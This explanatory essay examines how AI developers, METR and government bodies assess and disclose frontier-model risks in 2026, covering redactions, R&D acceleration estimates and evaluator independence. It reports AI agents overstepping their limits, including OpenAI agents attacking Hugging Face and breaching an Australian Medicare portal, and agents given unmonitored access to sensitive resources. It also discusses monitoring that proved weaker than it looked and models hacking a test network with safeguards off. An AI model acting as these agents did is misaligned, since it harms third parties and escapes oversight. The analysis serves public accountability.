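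The table covers two kinds of redaction. In 2025 Anthropic removed passages from its own report, and METR's review appeared in full. In November 2026 Anthropic removed passages that METR had written.

### What outsiders learned from the August report

Anthropic's August 2026 report covers the models it had on 15 July. The 186-page public version deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. An outside reader's LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains only the misalignment section, because Anthropic set out its argument less formally in the other two.

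Anthropic presents its misalignment argument as a series of numbered claims. It argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, and that the known kinds of misbehaviour are unlikely to do great harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects everything it does and that nobody has noticed. If a model did misbehave, the company thinks its safeguards would probably limit the damage. It also lists ways in which it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It concluded that the risk was low, having previously called it very low.

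Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* focused more on the company's mistakes. Its headings include one about Anthropic training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and another about unrestricted AI agents having unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had disclosed these incidents itself, so a commentator with no special access could report them.

Outsiders could therefore follow the argument, criticise its logic and learn about several embarrassing episodes, but they could not tell whether the evidence Anthropic had withheld supported or undermined the published evidence.

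### October: low risk, but weak reasons for thinking so

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) answered part of that question on 20 October, at least seven weeks after the report came out. The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight. They read the internal version of the report but had no wider access to data or staff.

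The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have shown up. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

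A newspaper could accurately report that METR agreed with Anthropic and still leave out the most important part of the review, the reason the risk is low. If a model cannot do serious harm, the public is safe even if the model has bad intentions and nobody is watching it closely. But Anthropic keeps making its models more capable, so this kind of safety will not last unless alignment and monitoring also improve.

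The finding about monitoring is a clear example of what private access can add. Everyone who read only the public version had the same reason to overrate the monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues could tell them that the published evidence made it look stronger than it was. They did not publish the examples, so readers still do not know how much weaker it was.

METR's review was harsh, and Anthropic had the right to veto all of it, but the company let it be published without redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and method after hearing from Anthropic but left their conclusions alone. This is good evidence of how Anthropic behaved on this occasion, but weaker evidence about the veto in general, because the public may never learn of a review that a company blocks.

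### Eleven weeks of internal data

By then METR was also working on a much larger study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement was due to AI. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or a little over half a year of one person's time. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI.

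AI that speeds up AI research matters because it could produce more capable models sooner, and those models could speed up the research further. Safety tests, laws and outside reviews would then have less time to keep up.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

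| Basis of the estimate | Current rate of progress, compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence the public cannot see | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

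The confidence interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any change. The figure was lower when all developers were included, which METR suggested may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

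METR's access to Anthropic made a visible difference here. Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with progress jumping once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continuing at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had doubted that explanation but thought it defensible until METR added the scores of unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones.) METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so models that never went on sale still counted. It worked from records and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

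METR found it harder to identify the cause of the acceleration than to measure the rate. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now used AI to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up overall progress as much, since researchers may still have to wait weeks for a training run and their extra experiments may all fail.

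Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, tried to reconcile these figures. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that more capable models come from more computing power as well as better software, so for AI to double overall progress, software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. To improve software, researchers also need computing power for experiments. If their work and this computing power matter equally, software progress speeds up by the square root of the researchers' speed-up, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²). Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

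That is surprisingly close to the 12 times that employees reported, but the agreement proves little because the estimate rests on a simple model of research, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. The calculation also assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this.

### Not yet by a factor of two

The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. According to Cotra's summary, the company crosses it when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as they did in their fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

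In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

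Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate. But Anthropic told the public flatly that it had not reached the threshold while admitting in private that it might have. Apple's Twiggy disk drive raised a similar problem, because investors knew that any new product might be late but did not know what Apple's own tests had found. The omission is also hard to defend on grounds of secrecy. A competitor might learn something from the exact value of an internal indicator, but it is hard to see what it could learn from the words "it seems plausible".

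On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. The same week, investors read in Anthropic's prospectus that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

| Source | What the writers had seen | Judgement |
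|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report, August | Everything | Not yet a factor of 2 |
| Anthropic, private report, August | Everything | Probably just below 2, but plausibly above |
| Anthropic, prospectus, November | Everything | May imminently cross the threshold |
| METR, November | The private report and internal data | Plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July |
| Cotra, November | METR's public assessment | Appears to have crossed it already |

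Cotra reached the firmest conclusion despite having seen the least. METR's word "plausible" fits the published evidence better than "already", because METR didn't use the policy's baseline. That baseline is the *fastest* sustained period before AI mattered much, while METR compared recent progress with the whole stretch from March 2024 to October 2025. Part of that stretch was relatively slow for Anthropic, which could exaggerate the later acceleration. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year over the whole stretch but by 12 in its fastest part, later progress of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the first rate but only about 1.6 times the second.

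The correction also came late, as METR's review was published 16 weeks after 15 July, the date the report covers. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, they made as much progress in those 16 weeks as they used to make in about 32.

### The evidence behind the estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the top that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

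In a table, METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and it said that it had described, there or elsewhere, every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. These terms were still stricter about disclosure than the ones METR had accepted earlier in the year for a study of several AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mentioned redactions only if METR considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that companies had removed interesting supporting details without notifying readers.

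Readers can now see that material has been redacted, but they cannot judge how much difference it makes. The public benchmark analysis allows for an acceleration of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR preferred a figure of about two, partly because of evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen. Even with that evidence, its team was not unanimous, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might well read such ambiguous evidence differently, which is a good reason to show it to more of them. Judge Walker had a similar difficulty with Seagate, where capable analysts looked at the same company and disagreed.

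Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. This was a serious loss, because bottlenecks determine how much further the research can accelerate. If a shortage of computing power for experiments will soon slow the research, the speedup may peak at a factor of two. METR reported that it had found nothing that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but readers have to trust this finding without seeing the analysis.

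Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its scaling policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. The second reason deserves some weight because, if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing a method for achieving it would hurt the public as well as Anthropic's profits. But a company could use the same argument to withhold nearly anything it wants to hide about its research, and only someone who has seen the material can tell whether the argument applies.

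In 2025 METR looked at the redactions and told readers they were reasonable. In 2026 it reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said the result left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR saw far more of Anthropic's evidence in 2026 than in 2025, but it could publish a smaller share of the most important evidence.

The press quickly reported the main result. The Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), began its summary by saying that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an independent monitoring group. That is close to METR's conclusion, but it omits the range of 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR's finding that Anthropic's public wording had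 been too confident is harder to summarize in a sentence, and understanding it requires knowing what the company had written in August.

### Is METR independent?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. It did receive free tokens (credit for using Anthropic's models) and used most of them to analyse data. METR says on its website that several of the companies whose models it tests give it access and tokens. None of this resembles the bonuses that tied Enron's analysts to its banking business. But METR could not do much of its work without the companies' cooperation, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

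*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The essay responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who proposed in September that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's and compared those evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks.

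The charge that METR is too close to AI companies rests largely on what METR itself has disclosed: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges credits METR with candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and SE Gyges believes METR would probably fail a similar test.

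Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, sets out a narrower standard, under which evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part better than another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled way of paying for such work and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Neither company's financial criteria cover friendships with evaluators.

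METR's record is the best available evidence on whether its ties have softened its judgement, and it is mixed. In every review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. But in May it rejected the evidence behind that conclusion, in October it called the case far from adequate, and in November it disagreed with the company about the threshold. A group that wanted to please Anthropic would be very unlikely to have written these things. Mowshowitz adds that METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

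An evaluator more distant from Anthropic might still have disagreed about the overall risk. Nobody outside can test this while the evidence is secret, and METR's agreement is most valuable where readers cannot check it. The November finding was also not clearly bad for Anthropic, because the company was about to sell shares and investors may be pleased to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

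SE Gyges's complaint about staffing is a little weaker since September. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six people are still very few for the tasks Amodei had in mind, which included checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and assessing how it trains its models.

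The new terms also address part of the complaint about authority. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, reported that they let METR publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. METR had published its own approach to risk assessment a day before Anthropic's announcement. Under that approach, it had the right in November to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. These rights stop a company from blocking a review or hiding that it has cut one, which are two of the easiest ways to mislead the public through an evaluator.

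Anthropic can still demand redactions and decline requests for data, as it could during the November study. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which has discussed becoming one of Anthropic's evaluators, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. A second team cannot repeat an analysis if the data are secret.

SE Gyges is right that the comparison with bank supervisors fails. A supervisor has legal powers over a bank, and the bank cannot end the supervision, whereas METR reviews Anthropic's reports only because Anthropic allows it. If METR found something alarming and Anthropic ignored it, METR could tell the public and hope that someone with more power acted.

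But METR describes its purpose as informing the public, which is more modest than controlling a company, and it has had some success at that. Without METR, nobody outside Anthropic would know that the monitoring looked weaker in private, that the company had privately thought it might have crossed its threshold, or that its unreleased models fitted a faster trend. SE Gyges wrote before METR published any of this, and "no" is too strong if the question is whether METR tells people things they could not otherwise learn.

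Getting the rest of the evidence would take legal power. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions if there would otherwise be no assessment, but he urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested. Legislators could then read METR's full assessment and question the company about it without publishing details that might help its competitors.

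## Government AI safety institutes: what they learn and what they publish

Unlike METR, a government body can have legal power over a developer, and it answers to elected officials. It may also be able to protect people who never hear about a danger. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a post by Britain's science ministry and its National Cyber Security Centre, describes weekly sessions in which officials used advanced AI models to scan the government's public code for unknown flaws. If they fix a flaw in a benefits website, for example, its users are safer.

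Three governments have set up bodies or procedures to examine advanced models, on very different terms.

| | UK: AI Security Institute | US: voluntary framework | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis of access | Agreement with each developer | A presidential order that invites developers to take part | The AI Act |
| Who can refuse | The developer | Officially, the developer | Nobody, if the Office makes a lawful demand for documents |
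| What the public sees | The results the institute chooses to publish | The order, but not the framework or the test results | Summaries at most |
| What follows from a bad result | A warning to the developer, to ministers or to the public | Unknown; the order gives officials no power to block a release | A request for corrective measures |

### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister answers to Parliament for its work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the institute's mission as "to equip governments" with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, so the public is a secondary audience.

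AISI has no legal right to test a model, so each developer decides what to show it. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic gave the institute no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September. Lena allows that Anthropic may have acted in good faith, but AISI had no power to require access.

OpenAI let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test its most capable models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports how they did on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from a security firm. In its earlier simulations, AISI had planted a weak point for the models to find, but it planted none in this one.

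GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts it completed. An older OpenAI model failed every time. In April, the AI Security Institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through a smaller and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI published several caveats with the result. It ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the success rate does not apply to the versions customers use. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Attacking a real company with the public version of Astra would therefore be harder.

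Testing without safeguards is still useful because it shows what someone who got around them could do. The test may also understate the models' ability, because when a model succeeds every time, the result shows only the minimum it can do. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out for a lot longer.

OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk under its own Preparedness Framework, a level it reserves, roughly, for models that can attack well-defended systems without human help. AISI said its results supported the rating. Readers of a system card can't do this checking alone, so AISI's finding gives the public a much better reason to believe the company's warning. But OpenAI wrote the definition, and a simulated network is only a stand-in for the real systems that the definition mentions. OpenAI also decided for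 itself the separate question of whether it was acceptable to release a model with this rating.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI tested the newer model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released it within about a week, and AISI published its results about two weeks after the release. This delay in informing the public mattered less because OpenAI had announced its own rating at launch.

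The results spread quickly after publication, with most of their caveats intact. Constantin's article said just below the headline that the safeguards were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) put all three conditions in its opening paragraph and explained that the result did not mean anyone could use the public version to hack a real company. The headlines about Claude's blackmail test had informed readers much less well. The National Cyber Security Centre also gave organisations a way to act on the finding by telling them to reassess their defences now.

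It is much harder to say how much AISI learns but does not publish. There seems to be no public count of its tests. It had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Trends Report*, and some charts in that report use only a selection of its test tasks. Its work covers chemistry, biology and hacking, where detailed results could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues also describe problems that developers fixed after private warnings, which suggests that some of the most useful findings are never published.

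Without a count of AISI's tests, readers can't tell why it has published nothing about a particular model. If the institute published every test, they would know that it had not tested the model. As things stand, AISI may not have tested it, may have tested it and found nothing worrying, or may have found something worrying and told only the developer and the government.

### The US framework that nobody outside can read

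On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to set up a system for examining powerful models before release.

1. Officials run classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
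3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The tests deal only with cyber skills, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Taking part is voluntary, and officials cannot use these provisions as authority to require a licence. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, calls this a middle ground between formal government review and company choice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. The government had forced some of Anthropic's models off the market earlier in the year, so a developer thinking of refusing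 has to consider what else officials might do.

The order does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the closest American equivalent of AISI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the officials who wrote the framework only had to consult NIST's director. CAISI tests models under its own voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have had them since 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two older agreements had since changed to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. A new administration could presumably change them again.

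The White House said it finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the document contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September.

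The two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still declined to produce the key documents. The administration's letter of 30 October came with a list of withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises.

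| Withheld records | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation or legal advice |
| A draft executive order, identified as the record on legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the same information-sharing law; commercial confidentiality |

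The government withheld all 60 pages in full. It has a fairly good case on the messages, because foreign spies could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool to work out where to look for one. It is harder to see why all seven pages of the framework have to be secret, since the president's order already gives the 30-day period, the role of the NSA and the method of choosing partners. The framework may contain more sensitive details, such as the skill level at which a model is covered, but officials could black those out. Instead they said no part could be separated from the rest. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments.

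Two writers criticised the order within a week of its signing, for nearly opposite reasons. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad presidential discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The later secrecy strengthens Heath's objection. If Congress made the framework compulsory but left it secret, the government would learn more about the models, but the public would learn no more about what officials did with the information.

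### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act lets officials demand evidence that developers would prefer to keep private. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Martino Lena lists its main powers as demanding documents, evaluating models itself and requesting corrective measures. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

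Developers of the most powerful models must also tell the AI Office about "serious incidents" without undue delay (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their other duties, and those that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. The code sets out when developers must give the Office information, but largely lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it.

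Under the code, developers must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and risk reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a serious risk. The Office gets the longer documents, and citizens have to trust it to read them well.

California's law did not require OpenAI to report its July attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did report it to the AI Office. The Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, in which it can demand the missing facts, a power journalists don't have.

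Fischer and Presta add that OpenAI may not have had to report the attack in Europe either. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding.

Legal access also doesn't show an official how a developer reached its conclusions. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so the model sometimes refuses tasks during capability tests. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task.

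Suppose a model completes 40 tasks out of 100, refuses 30 and fails at 30. Counting refusals as successes gives a score of 70%, and counting them as failures gives 40%. Leaving them out gives 40 out of 70, or 57%. OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it. But an official who compares one company's 70% with another's 40% could conclude that the first model is far more dangerous, even if the two behaved identically.

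Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers must make such choices. Each developer would say what it chose and why. The Office would find the same information in the same place for every company, and would not have to decide which choice was right.

### Is telling the government the same as telling the public?

A developer could argue that people elect governments partly to deal with dangers they can't assess themselves, so a company that informs the government has informed the public's representative. Many dangers are handled this way. A gas company that detects a leak calls the emergency services, and it doesn't first have to teach nearby residents how to interpret its readings.

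The argument has a good deal in its favour. AISI worked with outside security experts to build a realistic network and tested models that had no safeguards, which almost no newspaper or campaign group could do. A government can also receive details that would be dangerous to publish. METR saw evidence that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked but could not share the examples. A regulator with a right to the same evidence could order improvements without publishing it. Requiring a developer to fix a model may also help bystanders more than a warning would.

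Unlike a gas company with a leak, AI developers can mostly choose whether to let the government inspect the problem. Fischer and Presta report that one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox, which was not a way to help officials protect anyone promptly. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such events.

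Governments want things from AI besides safety. The US order's stated policy is to promote innovation and security, and it includes a commitment to "global AI dominance". An administration that wants its own country's companies to win has a reason to withhold bad test results. It could also use its early access to reward some companies and punish others. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies and that the public should not trust it blindly. Allen's employer, Protect Democracy, is suing over the framework, so this is not a neutral source. But the administration can't show that it applies the rules fairly while they are secret.

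Voters are supposed to correct a representative who serves them badly, but they can do so only if they find out. If a model fails a classified test and officials allow its release anyway, voters can't hold that decision against them at the next election. Citizens can't sue over it under the executive order either, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Protect Democracy tried to obtain the rules through a law written for that purpose and received nothing.

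The danger of publishing findings explains only part of this secrecy. AISI told the public that two models could break into a well-defended network, how often they succeeded and what made the test easier than a real attack, without revealing how to attack a particular company. A government that receives a dangerous finding could usually publish the conclusion and withhold the method. It could also publish how many models it tests and how many warnings it gives, which would make its silence easier to interpret.

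A further difficulty is that developers sell their models around the world, but AISI answers to British ministers and the NSA to an American president. A hospital in Kenya is exposed to the same attackers as one in London or Chicago, and its patients can't vote for any of the officials who see the evidence. Conner notes that it is unclear whether the US framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Any such rule must have exceptions, because OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

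## Can informing experts discharge a duty owed to the public?

A developer that publishes a system card might claim that informing experts discharges its duty to the public, just as paying a lender's bank discharges a debt. That is true only if the developer has a moral duty to warn the people its models endanger, and if experts can accept the warning on those people's behalf.

### Why a developer might rely on experts

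Nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of what they believe. Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is therefore often rational to defer to experts. A patient has good reason to believe a diagnosis if she has good reason to think her doctor has good reasons for it, even if she could not understand those reasons. If she overruled the doctor after a few evenings of reading about the illness, she would probably end up with worse beliefs.

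Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. One group then spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If physicists can know a result that none of them could have checked alone, it is hard to insist that every member of the public must understand a system card.

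Telling everyone directly would also take a great deal of time and might achieve little. Anthropic's June card takes about 16 hours to read, so a million readers would together spend about 8,000 years of full-time work on it. Most would still be unable to judge the biology results.

Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, adds that making experts justify themselves to laypeople can distort their work, because many of their reasons make sense only to other experts. Experts who have to satisfy the public may invent simpler reasons, avoid choices that are hard to explain, or start to pursue whatever the public can measure. Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, long judged them mainly by how little they spent on running costs. Charities competed for better ratings by cutting those costs, until some had too few staff to work properly. If the public judged developers by a single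 safety score, a developer could easily concentrate on the tests that counted towards it and neglect dangers that are harder to summarise.

This argument supports writing system cards for specialists more strongly than it supports leaving the public out. Nguyen accepts that aggressive public scrutiny may be necessary where the stakes are highest or there is good reason to suspect corruption. Nguyen also discusses COMPAS, software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, a subject on which machine-learning experts have no special authority. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides that a model's benefits justify some risk of catastrophe. Biologists can help estimate that risk, but their training does not qualify them to decide how much of it other people should have to bear.

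In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, John goes further and denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be open or transparent. According to Moore (2018), John argues that laypeople have mistaken ideas about how science works, so seeing how scientists really behave can lead them to reject sound findings. John suggests that this happened in the "climategate" affair, after someone published climate researchers' stolen emails. He thinks scientists should sometimes "well-lead" their audience, the benevolent counterpart of misleading it.

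Relying on experts to inform the public is a poor model for a company that profits when people believe its product is safe, even if it has merits for climate science. Anthropic told the public that AI had "not yet" doubled its rate of progress, but included its doubt about that claim only in the private version of its report. Leaving out the doubt made the public message simpler and also more reassuring.

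### Intermediaries the public did not choose

Paying a lender's bank settles a debt because the lender chose the bank and authorised it to take the money. Similarly, the law generally treats telling someone's agent about a matter within the agent's authority as telling that person. The agent has a duty to pass the information on, and a client harmed by the agent's silence can sue.

Journalists, academics and METR are not the public's agents. Nobody appointed them to that role, they can stop whenever they like, and they have no legal duty to tell the public what they find. METR does have a legal duty to Anthropic under its confidentiality agreement, and if its wish to inform people conflicts with that agreement, only Anthropic can go to court. Government officials come closest to being the public's agents because voters choose their governments, but people in other countries have no such representative,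 and voters often can't find out what officials have learned.

The experts' lack of a duty to the public matters more than the fact that the public didn't choose them. An unconscious patient doesn't choose the emergency doctor, but the doctor still has to treat her properly and answers to her if the treatment is careless. Glynn Davis hadn't chosen the medical society that organised his polio vaccination either, but he was left unprotected because nobody at the clinic regarded warning him as their job.

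The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes a different objection, that publishing information is not the same as communicating it. In *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*, she notes that many British institutions seemed to be less trusted after fifteen years of new transparency requirements. An organisation can be transparent by disclosing information that nobody reads, but to communicate, it needs an audience that can follow what it says and judge whether to believe it. By this standard, posting a system card makes a developer transparent but doesn't by itself communicate anything to the public.

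Disclosure can also give more power to the people who interpret it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that transparency about the algorithms governments use to make decisions creates a troubling kind of dependence, even though it promises to empower individuals. A citizen who needs an AI expert to explain the government's algorithm has to trust the expert as well as the government.

### Whom to believe

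By November 2026, Anthropic, METR and Ajeya Cotra had publicly given different answers on whether AI had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress. Lay readers could not check the analysis, so they had to decide which of the three to trust.

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge which experts to trust. All five are harder to use when the subject is catastrophic risk from AI.

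| Evidence | What a novice can look for | Difficulty with AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other doesn't | The better debater may know less |
| Agreement | Most other experts take the same side | They may all be relying on the same source |
| Credentials | Respected institutions trained or approved the expert | Testing AI models is a new field with few settled qualifications |
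| Interests | One expert gains from a particular answer | Developers employ many of the people who know most |
| Track record | The expert's earlier predictions came true | Events that would settle the question are rare |

An expert's interests are probably the easiest thing for a lay reader to judge. Goldman cites a 1999 study which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knows nothing about viral capsids can still take into account who wrote the system card.

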